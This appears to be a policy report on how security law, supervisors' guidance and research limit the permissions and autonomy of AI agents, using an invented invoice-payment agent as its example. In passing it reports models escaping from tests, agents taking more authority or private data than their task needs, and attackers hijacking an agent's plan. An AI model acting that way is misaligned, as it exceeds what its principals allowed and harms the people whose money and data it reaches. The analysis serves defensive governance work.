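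Other guidance adds little on tools or permissions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July, explain duties such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Mishcon de Reya points out that they include wording aimed at agents, but an agent that discloses it is an AI can still have far too much access. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, could matter more in the long run, because classification decides whether Articles 14 and 15 apply to an agent.

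The code's chairs and vice-chairs gave one reason to think the Act fits badly. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. In their 2025 statement, they warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or consider measures based on capability. They were concerned with frontier AI in general, but the criticism is stronger for agents. Training computation doesn't measure what someone later connects to the model, and a modest model with a bank login can do more financial damage than a much larger one that can only write text. Annex XIII lets the Commission partly correct for this, one model at a time.

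More fundamentally, the Act places its duties on people who often don't set an agent's permissions. A company might buy an agent to check staff expenses and give it a login that can also pay any supplier. Checking expense claims against receipts isn't one of the listed high-risk uses, so Articles 14 and 15 wouldn't apply even after December 2027. Article 55 binds the model's provider, which has never seen the login, and a false payment by one firm isn't a systemic risk. The agent may have to disclose that it is an AI when it writes to employees. Giving the agent this unnecessary right to pay suppliers doesn't breach the Act, although OWASP would tell the company to fix that first.

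## Security laws, supervisors' rules and procurement terms that reach agents

EU security law requires banks and cloud providers to apply least privilege whatever software they run. A bank or cloud provider whose expense agent can pay any supplier may well breach that requirement, even if it doesn't breach the AI Act. US federal agencies have had a similar duty for about twenty years. The drafters weren't thinking of AI agents, so how well these rules fit depends on their exact wording.

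### Cloud providers and other digital services

NIS2 is a 2022 EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies what the directive requires of eleven kinds of digital business, including cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. Under point 11.2.2(a) of the annex, these companies must follow the principles of "need-to-know, least privilege and separation of duties" whenever they grant or withdraw access. Need-to-know means granting access only to the information a job requires.

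This regulation's wording fairly clearly covers the account of an agent that has its own login, although the agent isn't a "user", because a recital reserves that word for natural and legal persons. Point 11.2.2(a) covers access rights without mentioning users, and point 11.1.2(b) requires access policies to "address access by network and information systems". Another recital gives applications as an example of such systems, and an agent with its own login is an application with access rights.

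The regulation applies less clearly if the agent works under an employee's login. It restricts identities "assigned to multiple persons", but an employee and an agent count as only one person. A supervisor would do better to rely on point 11.5.2, which requires companies to set up unique identities for systems as well as users.

The regulation gives an inspector more to check than the one-sentence limit in the European standard EN 304 223. Companies have to keep a register of the access rights they grant, log how they manage those rights, review them at planned intervals and document the results. Their asset inventory must also describe their operations and services. An inspector could find the expense agent's right to pay suppliers in the register and ask what it was for. But no provision requires the company to match each right to a task, so it doesn't have to record the answer in advance.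 The company also chooses how often to review the rights.

Some of the regulation's requirements apply only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", and a company that leaves one of these out must document why. Point 11.2.2(a) has no such qualifier. A company too small to meet a requirement can take compensating measures, such as closer monitoring. National authorities supervise compliance, and NIS2 requires the maximum fine for the most important companies to be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

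This duty is binding and does not visibly draw on OWASP. In a recital, the European Commission names general security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002 as its sources.

### Banks and insurers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial entities since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the details. Its Article 21, which Advisera's *Article 21* reproduces, requires financial entities to "develop, document, and implement" a policy that assigns access rights to their computer systems and data "based on need-to-know, need-to-use and least privilege principles". The policy must also cover remote and emergency access.

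This wording covers an agent's account because it applies to rights to the firm's systems, whether a person or software holds them. Article 21 also addresses two problems that agents make worse.

The first is harmful combinations of permissions. The policy must separate duties to prevent "combinations of access rights that may be used to circumvent controls". An expense agent that can both approve a claim and pay it has such a combination, even if its job requires both rights. OWASP's customer service agent, which looks up valuable records and then emails them out, is a harder case. Its two rights are harmful together, but to apply the rule, a supervisor would have to identify a control that they circumvent.

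The second is accountability. Firms must limit shared accounts "to the extent possible" and ensure that users can always be identified for what they do. If an agent acts under an employee's login, the log records its actions as the employee's, much as the logs in the six agencies' procurement example recorded an attacker's payments as a trusted agent's. It is debatable whether an agent counts as a "user" here, but firms can hardly identify an employee's actions from a log that doesn't separate them from the agent's.

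Article 21 also requires firms to update access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. A supervisor can check this by comparing two dates. The firm still decides first how much access an agent needs, though the supervisor can challenge that decision. National financial supervisors do most of this work, the European Central Bank supervises the largest eurozone banks, and national law sets the penalties.

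### US federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires the head of each US federal agency to protect the agency's information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it, in proportion to the risk. The Act also makes certain NIST standards compulsory, and one of these, issued in 2006, directs agencies to choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The catalogue therefore has legal force for agencies that it doesn't have for private companies.

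The catalogue's least-privilege control, AC-6, covers "processes acting on behalf of users", so it applies to an agent that works for an employee. It less clearly covers an agent that starts on a schedule rather than at an employee's request, though that agent still acts for the agency's staff in a looser sense. NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI mentions agents in its discussion of AC-6, which would remove most of the doubt.

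CM-7, on least functionality, receives less attention but is closer to OWASP's idea of excessive functionality. An agency must configure a system to provide only the "mission essential capabilities" that the agency defines, and must prohibit or restrict the functions, software and services that it lists. If the agency defines a mail agent's essential capabilities as reading and summarising, an assessor who finds a send function among the agent's tools has found a breach, whether or not the agent's login would have let it send mail. CM-7 is also in the baseline for every system, whereas AC-6 is only in those for moderate-impact and high-impact systems.

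The weakness is that the agency fills in the blank. If it writes "office productivity" instead of "read and summarise mail", almost any tool will pass.

Every year, each agency's inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates the agency's security programme, and the White House budget office oversees the results. An agency that fails gets a critical report and may have trouble with its budget, but it is not fined.

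| | NIS2 regulation | DORA technical rules | FISMA and SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Eleven kinds of digital service provider | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Federal agencies, including for systems that contractors run for them |
| Who checks | National cybersecurity authorities | Financial supervisors | Inspectors general or outside auditors |
| Agent with its own account | Covered as access by a system | Covered as a holder of access rights | Covered when it acts for a user |
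| Agent on an employee's login | Conflicts with the duty to set up unique identities | Conflicts with the duty to identify users | Covered, but harder to restrict separately |
| Interval for reviewing rights | The company chooses | At least yearly, or six-monthly for critical functions | The agency chooses |

### Contract terms and state rules in the United States

Federal contracts extend some of these duties to private companies. Since 2016 a standard clause on basic safeguarding has required contractors to limit access to authorised users, processes acting on their behalf, and devices. Contractors must also limit access to the transactions and functions that authorised users are permitted to carry out. The clause applies to systems that hold non-public information from a federal contract, but not to purchases of off-the-shelf products. It doesn't mention AI, but it covers an agent acting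 on behalf of an authorised user. It doesn't require contractors to limit permissions to what the agent needs, so a contractor can permit an agent to do everything and still comply.

Defence contracts go further, requiring suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, which includes least privilege and least functionality. In November 2025 the Defense Department began phasing in a certification scheme in which outside assessors check many of these suppliers. The defence authorisation act for 2026 also required the department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write it into procurement rules. Suppliers have to follow that framework only once their contracts require it.

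Contractors that misreport their security can be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the act. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its security controls, and an outside consultant later scored it at minus 142. The case did not involve agents, but a contractor that certified least privilege while running an agent on an administrator's login would face the same kind of legal risk.

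Some state rules also limit access. New York's financial regulator requires the companies it licenses to restrict each user's access to non-public information to what the user's job requires, and to review that access at least annually. An agent doesn't have a job in the usual sense. An agent that uses an employee's login gets the access suited to that employee's whole job, though it may be doing only a small part of it. A sensible reading would limit the agent to the access its own task requires, but the rule doesn't specify this.

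Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This makes it more expensive for a company to let an agent decide too much, provided that someone is harmed, sues and can prove the rest of the case. The law doesn't limit what an agent may decide or require anyone to approve its actions.

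### A supervisor's guidelines that cover agents

Singapore has rules for banks that expressly cover AI agents, separate from IMDA's voluntary framework. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the document, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, lists AI agents among those forms.

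Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises the key expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and deal with risks from other companies' AI, all in proportion to the risk. These expectations concern how an institution is run, and could apply as easily to a credit-scoring model as to an agent that moves money. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what extra guidance for agents would be useful.

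Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines, on oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6, on life-cycle controls and capabilities, by 7 October 2028. Restrictions on an agent's tools would most naturally come under life-cycle controls, so a bank could have nearly two years before MAS expects them to be in place. The bank's existing technology risk duties still apply in the meantime.

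MAS can consider a breach of its guidelines when it assesses an institution's risk, but a breach is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. This puts much more pressure on a bank that needs its supervisor's goodwill than IMDA can, but less than a statute would.

### What the industry asked for

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with about 150 member firms, responded to MAS's consultation draft on 30 January 2026. ASIFMA (2026) observed that MAS acknowledged agents but still appeared to rely on the assumptions of traditional machine learning. It wanted principles instead of detailed rules, which might quickly become obsolete.

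ASIFMA's most concrete complaint was that the draft left unclear whether a bank would have to list several agents separately in the proposed AI inventory if they ran on one underlying system. The association warned that separate entries could make the inventory unmanageable.

Two agents on the same system can have very different logins. One might read market news while the other settles trades, and an inventory with a single entry for the system would hide the difference. Listing every agent separately would be a burden, though, especially if agents create other agents to help them. A workable compromise would be one entry for each distinct set of permissions, so that fifty identical agents share an entry and the settlement agent gets its own.

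ASIFMA also asked MAS to treat internal tools such as IT helpdesk bots as lower-risk, with minimal obligations, because they affect clients only indirectly. This seems right for a bot that only answers questions, but not for one that resets passwords or grants access. Dayos's ticketing agent, one of IMDA's case studies, does both without an engineer. An intruder who manipulated a similar agent at a bank could reach client data even though clients never see the tool. Elsewhere in its response, ASIFMA says risk depends on how an institution uses AI and on the potential impact, which is a better test than whether the tool is client-facing.

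### Customers' agents at the bank

The guidelines cover the AI that financial institutions use. MAS has begun to deal separately with customers' own agents. On 19 November 2026 its chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts because safeguards are still too weak (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*).

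Sharing the customer's login is one of the worst ways to connect an agent to a bank account. The bank can't tell the agent from the customer, so the agent gets all the customer's rights, including the right to empty the account, even if the customer only wanted a monthly budget. Least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its task requires, can't work until the bank can identify the agent separately.

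MAS is developing a "know your agent" protocol that would help banks determine what an agent is authorised to do and the limits of its access, according to CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026). If it works, a bank could refuse a transfer from an agent that a customer had authorised only to read balances. For now, MAS only advises consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts.

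On 3 July, MAS published an industry paper with banks and technology firms, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as a proposed framework for governing agents as they carry out financial tasks. The runtime focus is important because a check made when the agent acts can catch a payment that nobody anticipated when they set up its login.

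Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, wants institutions to limit agents' autonomy as well as their access. "Why would we grant an AI agent looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager?" he asked, as quoted by Tan (2026) in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*. If anything, an agent's boundaries should be tighter, because a bank sets a manager's limits partly on the assumption that the manager works at human speed and fears being sacked. Menon is no longer a supervisor, however, and his remark does not bind institutions.

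In June, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, called for tighter controls on agents and warned that the risks can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The board's recommendations bind banks only if national supervisors adopt them.

Beyond finance, Singapore's government said in October that it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI as systems become more autonomous (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). The study is not proposed legislation, and companies outside regulated sectors still have only IMDA's guidance on what they "should consider".

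### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. This puts a legal limit on autonomy, but much as in the EU, whether a system is covered depends on its use, such as in medical devices, hiring or loan screening. An office agent with far too much access would therefore usually not be covered.

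Under Japan's 2025 law promoting AI, businesses are supposed to cooperate with government policy but face no penalties if they don't. A regulator could use the law to encourage companies to limit their agents, but not to fine a company that ignored the advice.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3(b) requires officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on their hacking capabilities.

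Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for a licensing requirement, but it doesn't stop Congress from creating one. People sometimes misread such language as a ban on licensing.

The clause also has little bearing on excessive agency, since a company could give a licensed model a login with far more access than it needs. Rejecting licences for models doesn't settle whether deployers should have to limit their agents' permissions, and the order doesn't settle this for private companies.

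The order is firmer about the government's own systems. Section 2(c) gave CISA 30 days to release binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems. A related presidential memorandum of 5 June requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Controllable" is closer to a limit on autonomy than anything in the order, but without a test, an official could apply the word to almost any system that can be switched off.

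The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns that the voluntary arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking capabilities. Proposals for permanent rules include the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft that includes security testing for frontier models. Neither was law as of the Service's July report.

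### Does general security law make rules for agents unnecessary?

ASIFMA urged MAS to rely on existing frameworks and avoid parallel ones, and the same argument could be made against separate rules for agents. On permissions, the argument is mostly right, because the NIS2 regulation applies to an agent's account without mentioning agents and will apply to whatever replaces them. A second law repeating "least privilege" for AI would add paperwork and perhaps some confusion over which version to follow. Regulators would do more good by explaining how the existing duty applies, for example that an agent needs its own identity and that its task, not its owner's job, determines its access.

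General law leaves out many organisations. The expense agent's owner might be a furniture retailer that is neither a digital service provider nor a bank nor a federal contractor. The retailer has duties to protect personal data, but those may not cover an agent's unnecessary right to pay suppliers. Extending the ordinary access rules to more companies would fix this without a special rule for agents.

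Least privilege does not limit an agent's autonomy. Suppose the retailer corrects the login so that the agent can only pay employees' expense claims. The agent now has the least privilege its job allows, but it can still approve 500 false claims overnight without a person seeing any of them. Neither the least-privilege wording in the two EU regulations nor AC-6 would require anyone to check. These rules govern which systems an account can reach, on the assumption that whoever uses the account will make sensible decisions.

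Separation of duties helps a little, because a firm bound by DORA might have to give approval and payment to different parties. But Article 21 doesn't require either party to be human, so the firm could use one agent to check claims and another to pay them. If both agents run on the same model, a doctored receipt that gets past one may also get past the other.

An agent's autonomy affects how much access it "needs". An agent that matches invoices to orders needs to read two sets of files, while one told to "manage our suppliers" could plausibly need access to contracts, email and payments. Both could pass a least-privilege review, because the review takes the task as given. A company can therefore justify excess permissions by broadening the agent's task, which is the opposite of what OWASP intended. Under OWASP's principle of least agency, the company would also have to consider whether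 the agent should have such a broad task. General security law has no equivalent test.

Rules on autonomy are also less likely to become obsolete than ASIFMA's response suggests. A rule that a person must approve any payment above a stated amount would still work after a complete change of technology, and banks already apply such limits to their staff. Choosing the amount is hard, because a limit that suits a corner shop would stop a large bank's agents every few seconds. A law could let each firm set its own limit and require the firm to write it down before the agent starts work. That would be weaker than a fixed amount but much better than no rule, because an outsider could check the agent's payments against the written limit.

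### What an enforcement case would need

Regulators have punished excess access before, though the accounts belonged to people rather than AI agents. In 2018 Portugal's data protection authority fined a hospital in Barreiro €400,000 under the EU's general data protection law. One of its findings was that the hospital had 985 active doctor accounts but only 296 doctors. The authority could establish the surplus by comparing the two numbers, because nobody could dispute how many doctors worked there.

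A case about an agent would rarely be so simple. An inspector could count the agent's permissions just as easily, but the company would dispute how many it needed. That dispute would be short if the company had recorded the agent's purpose. Otherwise, the inspector might do better to cite the missing register or the overdue review than to prove that a particular permission was excessive.

Criminal law is a poor substitute for rules on how much access companies give their own agents. Section 4 of the executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, expressly including those "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". A company that gives its own agent too much access hasn't broken into anything and may well be the victim.

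Broad permissions can even make misuse harder to prosecute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not exceeded his authorised access under the main federal hacking statute, because he was entitled to use the database. His motive did not matter. By the same reasoning, someone who misuses an agent they are allowed to operate may not violate that statute if the company has given the agent access to every file. Other laws, such as fraud laws, might still apply.

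Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns an outsider's agent that allegedly failed to identify itself, and the EU AI Office's first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern models that escaped from tests. Neither of these prominent disputes requires a judge or official to decide how much access an agent's owner should have given it. An ordinary data breach seems more likely to raise that question, because an investigator who finds that an agent leaked customer records will want to know why it could read them.

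## Checking whether an agent has only what its task needs

An investigator who asks why an agent could read a file or pay a bill needs something to compare its access with. In an invented example, a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent has 14 tools but called only 5 of them in 1,000 logged runs. Its login can write to 9 database tables, but the job requires only 2. The agent may pay up to $5,000 without a person's approval.

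The agent never called 9 of its 14 tools (64%), a figure that comes from a log of what it did. It also doesn't need 7 of its 9 write permissions (78%), but that figure depends on someone's judgement about what the job requires.

### Why a log can't settle need

Suppose one of the nine unused tools reverses duplicate payments, and one run in a thousand needs it. The chance that no run needs it in 1,000 independent runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a company that removed every unused tool would have a 37% chance of removing this one. Checking about 3,000 runs would reduce that chance to 5%. Both figures assume that runs are independent, but needs can depend on the time of year. A tool for closing the books in December won't appear in a log from March, however many runs the log covers.

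A reviewer can still infer from the log that some of the nine unused tools are almost certainly surplus, or needed less than once in a thousand runs, but not which ones. If the agent needed each tool once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, the chance that none of them would appear in the log is about 1 in 8,000.

Logs can also make an agent's needs look larger than they are, because agents use tools they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that could choose between weaker and more powerful tools. Most of them sometimes picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked, and did so much more often after a tool had failed. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models often use a broad tool because a request covers several items, even when they could use a narrow one repeatedly. The invoice agent might likewise use a bulk editor to mark forty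 invoices as paid, so the five tools it called may include some it doesn't need.

A log may also be incomplete. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that tools may operate outside the monitored part of the system. They recommend that agents have no write access to logs. An assessor should check that this is the case before relying on a log.

### "Process invoices" or "run accounts payable"

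The company could describe the same agent's job in two ways. "Process invoices" might mean matching each invoice to an order, paying it and reversing any duplicates. "Run accounts payable" could also include adding suppliers, updating their bank details, negotiating payment dates and correcting the ledger. The invented figures might then look like this:

| | "Process invoices" | "Run accounts payable" |
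|---|---|---|
| Tools the job needs, out of 14 | 6 | 11 |
| Surplus tools | 8 (57%) | 3 (21%) |
| Tables the agent must write to, out of 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Surplus write permissions | 7 (78%) | 2 (22%) |

By defining the agent's task as "run accounts payable", the company makes most of the surplus permissions count as necessary without changing any of them. That definition is closer to a role than a task. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might need, whatever task it is working on.

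Vague wording also affects what agents do. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on requests involving private data, and all seven retrieved significantly more than the request authorised. Of everything they measured, the request's specificity best predicted how severe the excess was.

None of the official texts closes this gap. Singapore's IMDA advises organisations to give agents "only the minimum tools and data access needed" for the task. The six agencies' guidance limits privileges to "the minimum required for its task". The European standard EN 304 223 allows permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality" and requires a risk assessment. NIST's control AC-6 limits access to what specified tasks need. Under all four, the agent has far too much access if its task is to process invoices, but only a little too much if its task is to run accounts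 payable.

The differences in wording matter in some edge cases. IMDA's sentence covers tools themselves, so it would rule out an unneeded currency calculator that touches no other system. The sentence in EN 304 223 would not, because the calculator has no permissions on other systems. But an assessor applying any of the four could answer only some of the questions from records.

| Question about the invoice agent | What answers it |
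|---|---|
| Which tools does it have, and which has it called? | Configuration and logs |
| Which tables can its login write to? | The database's list of permissions |
| Did anyone assess the risk of those permissions? | The risk assessment, if there is one |
| Did it pay more than $5,000 without approval? | Payment and approval records |
| Does it need the nine tools it never called? | The company's description of the task |
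| Does it need to write to two tables or seven? | The company's description of the task |
| Is $5,000 a sensible limit? | The company's judgement of acceptable risk |

### Two correct answers to one question

A precisely described task doesn't always have a single smallest set of permissions. Microsoft and Google publish tables of the operations each permission allows. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from these tables and looked for the smallest set of permissions that would complete each one.

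Often, any of several sets of permissions would have been enough for the task. For example, software that manages application registrations through Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, can use either of two sets. One allows 243 operations, including 153 that change data. The other allows 297, but only 20 of them change data. Each set allows operations that the other doesn't, so the better choice depends on whether the main worry is how much the agent can reach, which favors the first set, or how much it can change, which favors the second.

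Depending on the type of authorisation, between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks had no single minimum, compared with 3.2% of Google's main set of tasks. These rates describe the vendors' permission tables. Nobody has published the workloads needed to work out how often a deployed agent would face such a choice.

Microsoft's own four-level privilege scale doesn't help much. For one task, either of two permissions is enough, and both are at the scale's top level, even though one gives access to 355 operations and the other to 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the agent's access. That is sensible, because choosing between broad read access and narrow write access is a decision about risk, and the approver should have to defend it.

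### How much autonomy is $5,000?

An assessor can count tools and tables, but the agent's freedom to decide is harder to measure. The $5,000 limit applies to each payment, so the agent could make 500 payments of $4,999 overnight and send out nearly $2.5 million without breaching it. It could also split a $12,000 invoice into three payments. A daily limit would reduce the first danger, and a limit per invoice would stop the second. The company could instead limit how many steps the agent takes between approvals, or how many irreversible actions it takes.

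These are different measures of autonomy, and the official texts don't share one. IMDA lets the company decide the amount, the six agencies let each organisation decide which actions are "high impact", and the sentences from EN 304 223 and AC-6 don't cover approval.

Software adds to the problem because it commonly attaches permissions to whole functions. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that a typical authorisation system lets an agent use the transfer function in general, even when the user's task is only to send Bob $100. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool, the details of the call, how much data comes back, and what authority a sub-agent receives. A payment limit is one of the details of the call. An assessor who checked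 only the list of tools would see one payment tool that the job requires and approve it, whether the limit was $50 or $5 million.

If 99 in every 100 of the company's past invoices were below $800, the company should have to explain why its agent can pay $5,000 on its own.

### Surplus access in real tools

Researchers have found that many of the tools agents use have broad access, but they have had more trouble showing how much of that access is unnecessary. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed 2,562 applications built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. They found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. These counts measure what the applications can reach, and many applications need that access, as a weather tool needs a network.

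An agent can end up with more tools than its task needs without anyone choosing them. GitHub's official MCP server, a popular one, offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Most programs that connect agents to such servers give users no easy way to select only the safe tools. Almost all these programs also switch on new tools automatically when the server adds them, so an agent can gain a delete function in an update that nobody at the company reviewed.

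Two studies come closer to measuring what a task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. According to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), *SkillScope* showed that whether a skill has too much privilege depends on the task. A count of over-privileged skills would therefore mean little without a list of the tasks. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculated the permissions that tasks required and identified six over-privileged deployments among real connectors, the add-ons that link AI assistants to services such as email.

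Research on ordinary software has found a similar problem. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) compared the permissions that third-party Microsoft 365 apps request with what the apps are supposed to do, and concluded that apps commonly have more access than they need. Most of these findings concern tools and apps before a company sets them up for a job. They make it likely that deployed agents also have too much access, but a study of deployed agents would need the companies' task descriptions, which few companies publish.

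### Letting software find the minimum

MiniScope calculates the minimum permissions for each task, so a company doesn't have to guess them in advance. It groups a service's functions by the permissions that authorise them, treats a permission that covers more functions as broader, and finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan. It then asks the user to approve any new permission and blocks every call outside the approved set.

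Calculating the minimum permissions for an agent's plan with MiniScope added only 1% to 7% to the running time. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the permissions, proprietary models chose the optimal set 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. The researchers used invented requests to ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. The user still matters a great deal because MiniScope takes the plan from the agent, and if an attacker has changed that plan, MiniScope will calculate the minimum permissions for the attacker's task.

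Coding agents also have trouble judging which permissions they need. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced a test of 120 realistic tasks in which a model must specify which files an agent may read, change or run. According to the summary in *From Procedures to Permissions*, models often leave out permissions that the task requires and include others that it doesn't. An agent that writes its own permissions could therefore be both unsafe and unable to finish its work.

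Tight permissions can stop agents from completing tasks, and the size of this effect varies enormously. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared five permission systems on 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that CAISI used for its hijacking tests. For each task, they generated calls that the task didn't need and checked which ones each system would allow. They weighted the calls by harm, so that an irreversible payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as a harmless read. They also ran the tasks with and without each system.

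| Permission system | Unneeded access left open, weighted by harm | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

In all five rows, Anthropic's Sonnet-5 model made the permission decisions or wrote the policy behind them. Small differences mean little, because the agents doing the tasks differed and Sharma and colleagues could score Auto mode on only some of the calls. But the gap between Progent and AC4A is too large to dismiss. They left almost the same amount of access open, but AC4A lowered the task completion rate by 35 percentage points, while Progent didn't lower it at all. With a smaller model making the decisions, AC4A lowered the rate by 46 points and Progent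 by 5.

In the system that *Progent* (2025) describes, a language model writes a list of permitted tools and details for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. Progent automatically accepts any change that narrows the list, but a change that widens it requires approval. The invoice agent's permissions could follow the same rule.

The comparison also included a simple list that allowed each task's required tools but didn't restrict how the agent used them. This list left 35.5% of the unneeded access open. Cutting the invoice agent from 14 tools to 6 would therefore be worthwhile but would leave much of the risk in place, since the agent could still use one of the six to pay the wrong supplier.

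Another approach is to train the model to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026) did this in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, training a small model on 1,500 tasks and testing it on 500 others. Its rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of test runs that it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. This shows that a model can learn to use less authority without completing fewer tasks. But the researchers had to define sufficient authority for each task before training, so this approach still requires a task description. Training is also weaker protection than withholding a permission, because an attacker may be able to persuade the model to use authority it was trained not to use.

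### What an enforceable test would need

An inspector could decide whether the invoice agent has too much access if a rule required a declared task, a list of the agent's permissions, a threshold or justification for each one, and an independent check.

The company would have to declare the task before the agent starts work, in enough detail to rule out some actions. "Match supplier invoices to orders, pay those that match, and reverse duplicates; never change a supplier's bank details" would be specific enough, while "Run accounts payable" would be too vague. A company could still declare a broad task to justify broad access, but it would have to take responsibility for that choice and assess its risks.

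The inventory should list every tool, every right attached to the agent's login and every limit on amounts. It has to come from the live systems, because declared permissions are unreliable. The permission field in agent skills restricts nothing, so a skill can reach far more than it lists (*Beyond Maliciousness*, 2026). *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), which analysed 10,008 public code repositories, found no standard format for permissions in agents' configuration files. Outside checks are still possible. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a toolkit that scans an MCP server's code and runs it in isolation to see what it can do. The inventory also needs a date and a fresh check whenever a tool changes.

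A percentage would be a bad threshold for unused tools. If a rule allowed no more than 10% of an agent's tools to go unused, the company could merge all 14 into a single "accounts" tool and report that the agent uses 100% of its tools. A better rule would require the company to justify each permission by linking it to a step in the declared task. The agent would then keep the tool for reversing duplicate payments, even though it has never called it, because the declaration includes that step. Eight tools and seven write permissions would match no step, so the company would have to remove them. If two different sets of permissions would do the job, the company would record why it chose one over the other.

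An agent's spending does need a numerical limit, and probably two, one per invoice and one per day. An inspector could then compare the agent's payments with those limits, as with any employee's spending authority.

An assessor could do the independent check by removing a permission and seeing whether the agent still does its job. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the instruction files that coding agents read. The software runs a task with every permission the file requests, then repeats it without one of them. If both results pass the same tests, the task didn't need that permission. In a trial, the method flagged all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

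The invoice agent has 14 tools and 9 write permissions, so each test invoice would take 24 runs, one with everything available and 23 with a single tool or permission removed. Fifty test invoices would take 1,200 runs, in a copy of the company's systems where no real money moves. The assessor can include a duplicate payment in the tests instead of waiting for one to appear in a log.

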